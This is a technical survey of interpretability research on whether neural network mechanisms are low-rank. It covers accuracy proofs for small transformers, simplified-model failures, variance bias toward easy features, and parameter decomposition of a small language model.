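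The attention matrix has a first singular value of about 7,800 and a second of about 13. The computation passes through 32 dimensions, so at most 32 singular values are nonzero and the effective rank can't exceed about 1.4. The single strong direction is also easy to interpret. On the query side, all 64 entries are close to 1/8, so the last token hardly affects the scores. On the key side, the entries rise steadily with the size of the token, so larger tokens get more attention. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the token increases by 1, so a token five below the largest gets roughly 1/480 of the largest token's attention.

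This short description depends on the order of the entries as well as the rank. Scrambling the 64 key-side entries would leave the singular values unchanged, but the circuit would then favour tokens in an arbitrary order that takes about 296 bits to state.

The second matrix copies the attended token to the output. For tokens above about 6, the largest entry in each row is on the diagonal, so the matrix resembles the identity. Only about one list in 7,000 has no number above 6. "Copy the token" is as short a summary as "attend to larger tokens", but it doesn't depend on the matrix having few directions. An exact identity for 64 tokens would have rank 64, and a network with 32 dimensions can only approximate it.

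### Using the rank-one reading in a proof

An interpretation can fit the inputs someone has examined but fail on others, so Gross and colleagues used their interpretations to prove lower bounds on each model's accuracy. A proof must use the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate, so a bound well below 99.92 percent means the proof didn't rule out errors that the model doesn't make.

The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations.

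A shorter proof, called cubic, uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For a given largest token and last token, if the model is right whenever the remaining positions all hold the same token, it is also right when they hold a mixture of such tokens. The proof therefore only has to consider lists with at most three different tokens, which gives at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations.

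The sub-cubic proofs use the interpretation of the attention circuit to avoid checking even these combinations. The last token hardly affects the scores, and much smaller tokens receive very little attention, so a proof can treat all sufficiently small tokens together and assume the worst one is present. Some versions go further, calculating only the strongest part of the attention matrix exactly and bounding the combined effect of the rest.

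| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention matrix | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank direct path | 63.3% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, both low-rank | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

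The guarantees are averages over the 151 models, and Gross and colleagues rounded the last two columns to powers of two. The sub-cubic proof takes about one-sixteenth as much work as the cubic proof, but its guarantee is 25 percentage points lower.

Replacing the attention matrix with a low-rank approximation doesn't save any operations at this size. With $v$ tokens and $d$ dimensions, it reduces the operations needed to handle that matrix from the order of $v^2d$ to $vd^2$, which would matter with a large vocabulary. The copying matrix still takes on the order of $v^2d$ operations, because the researchers found no efficient way to bound its errors without multiplying it out in full. They link this to a gap in their understanding of how the network copies 64 tokens through 32 dimensions. The two circuits are about equally easy to summarize, so the advantage of low rank here is that the nearly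 rank-one circuit would take less computation to check with a large vocabulary.

A proof's "unexplained dimensionality" is the number of free parameters someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming that the structure used in the proof is right. For the brute-force proof, the model is a black box that returns 64 scores for each of $64^4$ lists, which makes $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof describes the model with five matrices, three of 64 by 64 and two of 64 by 4. These have 12,800 entries, which matches the reported $2^{14}$ to the nearest power of two. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that shorter proofs require more understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the trade-off between a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee as a test of explanations in general.

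The weak directions strongly affected the proofs, even though the second singular value is about 600 times smaller than the first. A standard bound on the leftover part of the attention matrix gave a guarantee of only 28.4 percent. A sharper bound, which tracks how much each row of a matrix can vary, raised the guarantee to 67.5 percent for the same model.

Worst-case errors grow much faster when the approximation is applied to the factors of the attention matrix. Gross and colleagues also tried replacing each of these smaller matrices with a rank-one version. Each replacement introduced only a small error, but in the worst case these could combine into an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. The researchers speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If they are right, a mechanism could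 have low rank at every stage and still lack a short argument that the weak directions are harmless.

Across the 151 models, the interpretation tended to give a stronger guarantee the closer the attention matrix came to rank one. For the family of proofs with the clearest trend, the ratio of the first two singular values accounted for 41 percent of the variation between models. This ratio measures how much is left out by an interpretation that uses only the first direction, so it is useful once someone has interpreted that direction.

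The approach also works for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent.

### What happened when researchers extended the proofs

All 151 models used much the same mechanism, but networks trained on other tasks can differ more. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports on 100 networks with one hidden layer, trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. For example, a network might receive "swap the first two" and "reverse the order" and have to output the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing both. A proof based on the researchers' preferred explanation guaranteed nearly 100 percent accuracy for about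 half the networks but guaranteed nothing for the rest. Proofs based on an earlier explanation never gave a useful guarantee.

These zeros mean that the researchers couldn't prove a symmetry their explanation relies on, not that the networks performed badly. An explanation checked on one network may therefore fail on another with the same design and task. A researcher who examined only one network where the proof worked would have had no reason to suspect this.

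*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the method to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short children's stories. Its explanation comes from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary of features for many layers. The proof gives useful limits for individual layers but no useful ones for the whole model.

One of the main sources of error is that several features act on the same nonlinear unit. If each feature acted alone, a proof could add up their separate effects. But in a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature at a unit supplied on average only 30 percent of the total input from features. Penalizing such overlaps during training raised this share to 60 percent, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activations almost as well.

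They also tested keeping only the strongest feature at each unit in a middle layer of the model. A standard crosscoder retained 10 percent of the performance recovered by its full set of features, while one trained with the penalty retained 63 percent. The difference comes from how features combine inside the nonlinear units, which a count of features or directions would not capture.

### Low-dimensional copies that fail on new inputs

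Researchers often study a network by projecting its activations onto a few strong directions and interpreting what remains. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network simplified this way still behaves like the original.

They trained two-layer transformers to complete strings of balanced brackets with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. After `([]`, for instance, the only valid closing bracket is `)`. A known solution uses the first layer to count the nesting depth at each position and the second layer to attend to the latest opening bracket at the right depth. Plots of the strongest directions suggested that the trained networks did something similar.

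The keys and queries in the second layer had 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues collected them from 1,000 training strings and built a copy of the network that kept only their strongest directions. With four directions, the copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the copy's predictions often differed from the original's, which were still almost always right.

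Nearly every fresh string drawn in the same way as the training data has a new pattern, because there are about 35 million ways to arrange 16 pairs of brackets even before choosing their types. Friedman and colleagues report nearly identical results on such fresh strings and on their test set of long strings with new patterns. The strings with familiar patterns were all short, with at most 30 brackets. The four-dimensional copy therefore worked on an easy subset of the data and failed on much of what the network was trained to do.

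One reason is that the strong directions carry coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even. A layer that used only this distinction would handle `([]` correctly, because the latest opening bracket at an odd depth is the first one. After `([{}]`, the latest opening bracket at an odd depth is `{`, which already has a partner, so the layer would attend two levels too deep. The simplified copies made errors of this kind. On short strings with new patterns, they tended to attend to a position an even number of places away from the one the original attended to.

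Keeping eight dimensions still didn't preserve the network's behaviour on deeper nesting. The original network was about 75 percent accurate on strings nested deeper than the ten levels it was trained on. The eight-dimensional copy did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. At shallower depths the copy's mistakes resembled the original's, so a comparison limited to those depths would have made the copy look faithful. A second training run from a different random start gave a similar result.

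Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues built another copy in which each position attends only to its highest-scoring token. The copy matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone judging the original by this copy would overestimate how well the original handles new inputs.

They next trained larger transformers, with four layers and four attention heads (circuits that run in parallel) per layer, to predict the next character of Java code. When they reduced the keys and queries of one head at a time to fewer dimensions, the copies matched the original less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. This difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions tested. But they found no clear difference on Java code nested more deeply than the training data, perhaps because real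 code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

The effect was largest where the network had to copy something exactly. In one model, cutting a single head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on words that had appeared earlier to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in other languages. This head seems to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicts the same continuation. The mechanism is easy to describe, but in this network it depended on directions outside the strongest 16.

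Results were weaker on a third task, in which small transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplified copies remained just as faithful when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, but were slightly less faithful when sequences were longer than in training. Low-dimensional copies therefore don't always fail on new inputs. Friedman and colleagues tested only small models and simplified one component at a time.

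They suggest that some of the failures could disappear if researchers found the directions using a wider range of data. *AttSVD* (2026), a method for shrinking the keys and values that a language model stores while processing text, goes further and chooses new directions for every prompt. This suits compression, where nobody has to interpret the directions, but it would be less helpful to a person trying to understand the model, who would have a new set to interpret each time. The paper presents effective rank as a measure of how compressible each attention head's context is, and says that these measurements describe the geometry of what a head uses, not its meaning.

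In a separate study of brackets, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show why a single matrix may reveal little. They start from the fact that a pair of matched brackets should not affect later predictions, and prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, attention only needs to let the two brackets' contributions cancel. Many attention patterns do this, including equal attention to every position.

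An all-zero query-key matrix produces equal attention, so the attention circuit could have rank zero while the whole network still solved the task. In Wen and colleagues' proof, a six-layer network after the attention step does the rest of the computation. Its width may need to grow with the square of the number of bracket types times the square of the maximum depth, or roughly 40,000 for 20 types and ten levels. As with the lookup table described earlier, most of the complexity lies outside the low-rank part.

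This variety also appears in training. Wen and colleagues trained many transformers that reached at least 97 percent accuracy, and most didn't develop the tidy pattern of attending to the last unmatched bracket.

### Easy features take up most of the variance

Measures of activation dimension usually depend on variance, so they give more weight to signals that vary strongly. This would be reasonable if those signals mattered more to the computation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) designed experiments in which two signals mattered equally and measured how strongly the network represented each.

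In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 bits and learned to report two features of them through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one particular bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. At the last layer before the outputs, a simple cut-off was enough to read either feature, so the two played the same role from there on.

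The easy feature nevertheless accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature for about 5 percent. A plot of the two strongest directions showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network just reads one bit.

Lampinen and colleagues then kept only the strongest directions and tested what the network could still do. With two directions, its output was perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one, which needed at least four. The researchers also confirmed that the network used the weak signal. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's output for that feature on every input, without affecting its output for the easy one. This took a smaller shift than it did for the easy feature, because the signal was weaker.

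A measure based on variance understates such a computation because the next layer can amplify a weak signal. If the two features were the only things in the layer, with variances in the ratio 10 to 1, the effective rank of their covariance matrix would be about 1.36, although the network needs both directions equally. Shrinking the hard feature's signal to a tenth of its size and multiplying its outgoing weight by ten would leave every output unchanged but lower the effective rank to about 1.01. The layer would then appear almost one-dimensional, although the network would still compute two independent functions, one of them hard.

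Variance can also make a computation look larger than it is. The two features together account for little more than half the variance in the trained network. The network has two outputs, so only two directions in the layer can affect them, and activity in the others is irrelevant. Effective rank therefore gives too little weight to the hard feature and some weight to activity that doesn't affect the output. Ignoring variance wouldn't help, as Lampinen and colleagues noted in 2025, because the irrelevant directions would then count as much as the useful ones.

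The imbalance has at least two causes, one of which is that the network learns the easy feature first. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but remained.

The other cause is that a hard feature can be computed in more ways. "Exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is true" can be computed as "$X$ or $Y$, but not both" or as "$X$ without $Y$, or $Y$ without $X$". These use different intermediate signals, which a measure that covers only the final answer misses. The gap disappeared when the researchers both trained the hard feature first and counted every signal that depended on its four input bits.

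Given this second cause, one could object that the result isn't a bias, because the two features require different computations. The 2025 paper accepts this but argues that the usual analyses still lead people to wrong conclusions about what a network does. In one comparison, a network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature didn't look particularly similar to one another.

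Features present in 10 percent of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, although the network learned both perfectly. In transformers that output several features one after another, the earlier ones generally took up more variance. A feature's variance can therefore depend on the mix of examples or the order of the outputs, neither of which changes the function the network has to compute.

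The bias toward easy features sometimes reverses. With the Adam optimizer and a moderate amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training, the simple network came to slightly favour the hard feature. Ordinary image networks represented an object's colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly, but residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, favoured shape, the slowest to learn. So a researcher can't correct for the bias simply by assuming that weak directions hold the hard features.

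Intervening on a network doesn't fully solve the problem. Researchers usually choose which directions to change by looking for strong ones, so they may confirm that the easy feature affects the output and never test the hard one. The 2025 paper recommends starting from a complete account of the network's behaviour. In the two-feature network, this would quickly show that the strong directions don't explain one of the outputs. This approach is much harder to apply to a system whose full behaviour nobody can list.

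Sparse autoencoders may share the bias. Lampinen and colleagues warned in 2024 that these tools favour high-variance signals because they are trained to reproduce activations. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case that fits this warning in AlphaEarth, a model that represents each small patch of the Earth's surface as a list of numbers. The features that accounted for most of the activity closely followed the strongest directions in the data and mainly encoded a patch's location. A type of vegetation that grows on several continents could be split among several regional features. The paper suggests that the training objective is a plausible cause but doesn't test this by changing the objective.

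### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

If few dimensions and a short description were enough for understanding, the smallest networks should be easy to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. None of their weight matrices can have a rank above 37, because a matrix of rank 38 needs at least 38 × 38 = 1,444 entries. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest network takes under three kilobytes to write down.

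ARC offers the *AlgZoo* networks as hard test cases for interpretability research. Its researchers don't think the field is close to fully understanding these networks, at least by their demanding standard. *AlgZoo* also argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very large ones, so part of the difficulty may be that few people have tried.

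## Evidence from language models split into rank-one parts

The rank of a weight matrix describes the whole matrix, but a language model may use different parts of it for different words. Parameter decomposition tries to find these parts by writing a network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, chosen so that only a few matter on any one input. The method first used rank to measure how simple a piece is, but rank turned out not to be enough.

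### How total rank follows from description length

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). If a network stored the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, they would still expect a single direction in the space of all the network's weights to hold that fact. Removing the weights along that direction should change the output only on inputs that need the fact.

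APD trains a set of such directions, called components. They must add up to the original weights, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input, and each must be as simple as possible. Braun and colleagues defined "simple" using the minimum description length principle, counting the bits needed to state which components matter on an input, and how strongly.

Suppose there are 1,024 rank-one components and each strength takes 16 bits. Listing every strength takes 16,384 bits. If only ten components matter on this input, we can list just those ten, using 10 bits to identify each component and 16 for its strength, or 260 bits in total.

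Two rank-one components that always occur together are cheaper to list as one. Separately they take 2 × (10 + 16) = 52 bits. Joined into a component of rank two, they take 10 bits for identification and 32 for the two strengths, or 42 in total. With $C$ components and $\alpha$ bits per strength, a component of rank $r$ therefore takes $\log_2 C + \alpha r$ bits. Adding this up over the components that matter on input $x$ gives

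$$L(x) = \log_2 C \times (\text{number of components}) + \alpha \times (\text{their total rank}).$$

Braun and colleagues measure a component's simplicity by its total rank, which is the sum of its ranks in all the weight matrices it contributes to.

The value of $\alpha$ determines how finely the method divides the network. In the example, joining two equally common rank-one components saves bits only if each matters on at least 76 percent of the inputs where the other does. If $\alpha$ is zero, joining always saves bits and the method returns the original network as a single component. If $\alpha$ is very large, every component has rank one.

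This derivation does connect rank to description length, but the connection is limited because the formula counts only the bits needed to describe the strengths. It assumes the receiver already has the directions, so every rank-one component takes the same number of bits.

Since gradient-based training can't minimize rank directly, Braun and colleagues' method, APD, penalizes the sum of the singular values raised to a power $p$ between 0 and 1. This sum approaches the rank as $p$ approaches 0. Weight decay on a long chain of matrices penalizes the same kind of sum. In three toy networks with known mechanisms, APD recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One network computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and APD still found a separate component for each function.

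### Parts of rank one

An APD component can include weights anywhere in the network, so storing one takes as much memory as storing the whole network. For a model with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would take 280 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) avoids this by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A subcomponent of a 768 by 768 matrix takes only 1,536 numbers. The method fixes each part's rank at one in advance instead of minimizing it.

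The newer method also trains a function to estimate the importance of each component, whereas APD keeps a preset number of the highest-scoring components (Christensen and Riggs, 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*).

A subcomponent has an input direction and an output direction, like a term in the singular value decomposition. But the directions of different subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions. This allows for superposition, which the singular value decomposition can't separate.

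*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a complete language model and calls the new version adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, gives each one a "causal importance" between 0 and 1 for every token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, together with any selection of others rated 0, would leave the model's output unchanged. There are too many selections to test them all, so the training procedure tests random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

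### One rank-one part with several uses

Bushnaq and colleagues report that rank one is "not enough of a simplicity constraint". In some decompositions, they saw signs that a single subcomponent was involved in two unrelated computations. It seemed to take part in one when the input pointed strongly along its input direction, and in the other when the input pointed strongly against it.

A rank-one subcomponent can have two unrelated roles if a nonlinear function follows it. Suppose the subcomponent computes a number $a$ from its input, then sends $a$ to one ReLU unit and $-a$ to another. The units output 5 and 0 when $a$ is 5, and 0 and 5 when $a$ is −5. Later layers could use the first unit to handle French and the second to handle computer code. A person would then need two separate explanations of what the subcomponent does, even though it passes on only one number.

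Their cleanest example is a hand-built network from Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025). Gibson divides each layer into blocks of neurons and gives every circuit its own pair of blocks. The signal alternates between the two blocks from one layer to the next. Each layer also carries a code for the pair in use, which adds a large negative bias to the other blocks and keeps them at zero. Only one circuit is active at a time, so circuits can share blocks without interfering.

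In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers of width 21. The circuits fall into groups of eight that start from the same neurons, or equally into groups of eight that end at the same neurons. In the simplest case, there are eight starting neurons and eight target neurons, and the circuit from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ consists of a single weight $w_{ij}$. The matrix for this circuit has $w_{ij}$ in column $i$ and zeros everywhere else. All eight circuits that start at neuron $i$ have their weight in the same column, so their sum is

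$$\begin{pmatrix} w_{i1} \\ w_{i2} \\ \vdots \\ w_{i8} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \cdots & 1 & \cdots & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the 1 in position $i$. A column times a row always has rank one. Eight rank-one matrices can therefore hold all 64 circuits.

Before Bushnaq and colleagues changed the method, nothing in it favoured separating these circuits. Its main penalty counts the subcomponents that matter on each input. Only one circuit is active at a time, so the count is one whether the decomposition has 64 parts or eight. With eight parts, each would have eight unrelated uses, and a list of the inputs on which it mattered would mix all eight.

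### A penalty on frequent use

The two decompositions do differ in how often each part matters. If all 64 circuits are equally common, a part that holds eight of them matters on one input in eight, and a part that holds a single circuit matters on one in 64. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than in proportion to frequency. If a subcomponent matters on $s$ of the $N$ tokens in a batch, and its importance is always 0 or 1, the added penalty is

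$$\frac{s}{N}\log_2(1+s).$$

Suppose a part holds eight circuits and matters on 8,000 tokens, with each circuit accounting for 1,000 of them. The original penalty counts 8,000 uses whether or not the part is split. The new penalty falls from about 103,700 to about 79,700 after the split, leaving out the division by $N$. In general, splitting a part evenly into $k$ parts that never overlap saves about $\log_2 k$ per use, which is 3 here.

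The logarithm also has a justification in terms of description length. Suppose someone stores a subcomponent's numbers with $b$ bits each. Rounding then shifts the subcomponent by an amount proportional to $2^{-b}$. On each token where the subcomponent matters, a small shift changes the model's predictions by an amount proportional to some power $n$ of the shift. The total error over $s$ tokens is therefore $a\,s\,2^{-nb}$ for some constant $a$. Keeping this below a limit $\varepsilon$ requires

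$$b > \frac{1}{n}\log_2 s + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{a}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the error grows with the square of the shift, a subcomponent that matters four times as often needs one more bit per number. Counting these bits again on each of the $s$ tokens makes the total grow like $s\log_2 s$. The argument assumes that a shift of a given size is equally harmful for every subcomponent and harmless on tokens where the subcomponent is unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues say they found the formula mainly by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best choice.

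How often a part matters depends on the data as well as the weights. If every input used all eight of a group's circuits, it would be sensible to describe them as one part, but eight parts are better if each input uses only one circuit. The matrix is the same in both cases, so no property of the matrix alone, including its rank, can determine whether it contains one mechanism or eight.

### Splitting a 67-million-parameter model

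Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table of word vectors. They split the 24 weight matrices outside that table into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 of these were in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token.

| Layer | Subcomponents available | In use | Average per token |
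|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

That is about nine subcomponents per matrix for each token, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. The rank of the whole matrix wouldn't reveal this, because a matrix could use all 768 directions over a large body of text and still need only a handful for each token. In this respect the decomposition supports the idea that mechanisms are low-dimensional, but the relevant dimension is the number of directions needed for a single input.

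Nine directions per matrix still contain too many numbers for a person to read directly. Each subcomponent has 1,536 numbers in an attention layer and 3,840 in a feedforward layer, which processes each token separately, so 205 subcomponents contain between about 315,000 and 787,000 numbers. The decomposition is therefore useful only if the parts have roles a person can recognize.

The number of parts in use seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' settings. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold across four runs. Each decomposition used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, counting those active at least once per million tokens. In the same test on transcoders, which imitate a feedforward layer using a large dictionary of features, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size.

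The network that estimates causal importance has about 540 million parameters, based on its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it analyses. Nobody has explained how this network works. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents a variant of the method that uses less compute and recovers only the parts that process a chosen set of data.

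### What the parts respond to

Many of the subcomponents have short labels. In the second layer's attention, one responds to the word "it", another to words like "and", "or" and "but", and another to forms of the verb "to be". The network's designers did not define the parts that these labels describe. The subcomponents in this layer have weights spread over several attention heads, although researchers usually study attention one head at a time.

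One pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to recent tokens. One helps compute the queries and the other helps compute the keys. In several heads, their interaction is strongest between tokens that are close together. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, and removing any other query subcomponent had no comparable effect. As with the circuit that finds the largest number in a list, most of the behaviour comes from a single rank-one interaction that can be described in one sentence.

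These two subcomponents matter on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens, which points to a weakness of the frequency penalty. Splitting a part does not reduce the penalty if all the pieces are always in use. A commenter in *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, a LessWrong discussion of the method, expects VPD to have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model uses all of them on every token.

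Bushnaq and colleagues scored interpretability more systematically with a test called intruder detection. A language model receives several texts on which a subcomponent matters and one intruder on which it doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing gives 20 percent accuracy. The more the other texts have in common, the easier the intruder is to spot.

Subcomponents scored much better when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. With that cut-off, the subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained to imitate each layer, and better than transcoders trained to reproduce the whole model's output. The cut-off seems reasonable, since discarding the weakly important subcomponents hardly affected the model's predictions.

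This is good evidence that many rank-one subcomponents have a recognizable theme, but weaker evidence that rank is the reason. Every subcomponent has rank one, so rank can't explain why some score higher than others. The test also measures whether the texts have something in common, and a person could recognize that theme without understanding what the subcomponent computes.

Editing the model is a more demanding test, because a wrong label should lead to a bad edit. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the third layer that mattered for emoticons and changed its output direction by hand, which made the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". However, low-rank adapters trained on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they cherry-picked the emoticon example.

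*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, tried to improve the same model's German. Results got better once the author fine-tuned just the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This is a single informal result, but it suggests at least some labels are accurate enough to act on.

### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The 205 parts explain the model only as well as they reproduce it. The table gives the average error, or loss, in predicting the next token when different sets of subcomponents are present. The last column gives the share of the original model's total training computation that had been used when it had the same loss.

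| Subcomponents present | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents removes about 98 percent of the parts in use and typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 20 percent. That loss is modest given how much was removed, but because improvements late in training are small, it returns the model to its performance about 12 percent of the way through training. Whatever the model learned after that point may depend on parts that the decomposition treats as unimportant.

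The model predicted better when those parts were present at random strengths than when they were absent, so together they carry some useful information.

The decomposition also does badly when tested with a deliberate search for harmful combinations of adjustments. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimizer to adjust only the parts with low importance so that the model's predictions changed as much as possible. They measured the change by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. It reached 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. At 40, the altered model gives almost no probability to the words that were likely under the original.

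Some of this weakness may be unavoidable. If a network holds many circuits in superposition, the inactive ones each add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each contribute either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their sum is typically around 0.3, which the network can tolerate. If an adversary removes all the negative contributions, the remaining 500 or so add up to about 5. The inactive circuits then fail the test even though they do nothing useful here.

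For this reason Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking whether a decomposition survives the changes someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model. They don't think a good decomposition has to survive every possible attack. But they have no firm standard for how much robustness is enough, and they suspect a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

### Low-rank parts that explain nothing

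Without some robustness requirement, low-rank parts could reproduce a model perfectly and explain nothing about it. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a construction in which each training input $x$ has its own low-rank component $\theta_x$ that gives exactly the original model's output on $x$. This component has an importance of 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. One last component equals the original weights minus the sum of all the others, and has an importance of 0 on every input.

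These components add up to the original weights, and each training input needs only one low-rank component, whereas the real decomposition needs 205 subcomponents per token. The result is far better by those standards, but it is only a lookup table of the training data. Anyone could build it without looking at the model's internals, and it would give no guidance on new inputs.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight that multiplies its input by 3, and the training inputs are 1 and 2. The lookup table has a component of 3 for the first input, another component of 3 for the second, and a leftover component of −3. On the input 1, the first component alone gives the correct answer, 3. The second component is supposed to be unimportant there, so adding it should make no difference. But adding it changes the answer to 6, so the lookup table is not a valid decomposition.

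Braun and colleagues had made a similar argument for APD in 2025, using a set of unrelated expert networks instead of the lookup table. The examples also show why VPD doesn't divide a mechanism into smaller and smaller pieces to reduce the frequency penalty. A general rule cut into one piece per input would fail the test in the same way.

The network built earlier in this report from rank-one matrices stored a table, but this one may follow a general rule, in which case the table exists only in the explanation. So an explanation made of low-rank parts can be false even when it fits every example, and its low rank does not reveal the error.

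Even a faithful set of parts leaves much of the computation unexplained. Subcomponents can combine inside the same nonlinear unit, as crosscoder features can. In a first, crude measurement, Bushnaq and colleagues found that most pairs of subcomponents in the feedforward layers interact weakly, but a few subcomponents interact with almost all the others. The second layer has particularly many interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't yet shown that a person could work out the model's algorithm from the parts.

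They would like to minimize the description length of the computation itself, and they regard the rank limit and the frequency penalty as stand-ins for it. The frequency penalty corrects one way in which rank fails to measure complexity, and they say there may be others that nobody has found. They write that the field lacks a "principled, general-purpose measure" of how computationally simple a subcomponent is.

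### Low-rank attention outputs

Sparse dictionary learning, the more common approach, splits activations instead of weights, and its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder. Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs have an effective rank of only about 60 percent of the full dimension. They report that low-rank activations are harder for sparse autoencoders to handle, even though they have fewer directions to cover.

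To check that the low effective rank of attention outputs mattered to the model and wasn't an artefact of the formula, researchers removed the attention output in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then restored it one direction at a time, strongest first. About 39 percent of the directions (1,600 of 4,096) were enough to recover 99 percent of the lost performance. The feedforward layer's output needed 95 percent of its directions to recover as much. Attention outputs also had lower effective rank than feedforward outputs in several other model families, including GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

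Together, the heads of an attention layer have enough dimensions to fill the whole space. But their outputs can overlap, and the matrix that combines them shrinks some directions further. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the low rank to this matrix.

Many features of sparse autoencoders never become active. Wang and colleagues call a feature dead if it stays inactive over 10 million tokens. In a published collection of autoencoders covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they found more dead features where the effective rank was lower. When they used the standard method to train a million-feature autoencoder on attention outputs, 87 percent of its features were dead.

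A likely reason is that training starts with features pointing in random directions. If the model mainly uses 1,600 of 4,096 dimensions, on average about 61 percent of a random feature's squared length lies outside them. The autoencoders in these experiments keep only the few strongest features for each activation. A feature that lies mostly outside the dimensions the model uses is rarely among them, so training does little to improve it.

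Wang and colleagues therefore started the features inside the space spanned by the strongest directions. This reduced the number of dead features and improved the autoencoder's accuracy, but many features still died in the largest dictionaries. Adding an optimizer that does not update inactive features brought the share of dead features down to the under 1 percent mentioned earlier. An older remedy, an extra penalty meant to make features active, also left fewer dead, but the features it revived added little to accuracy.

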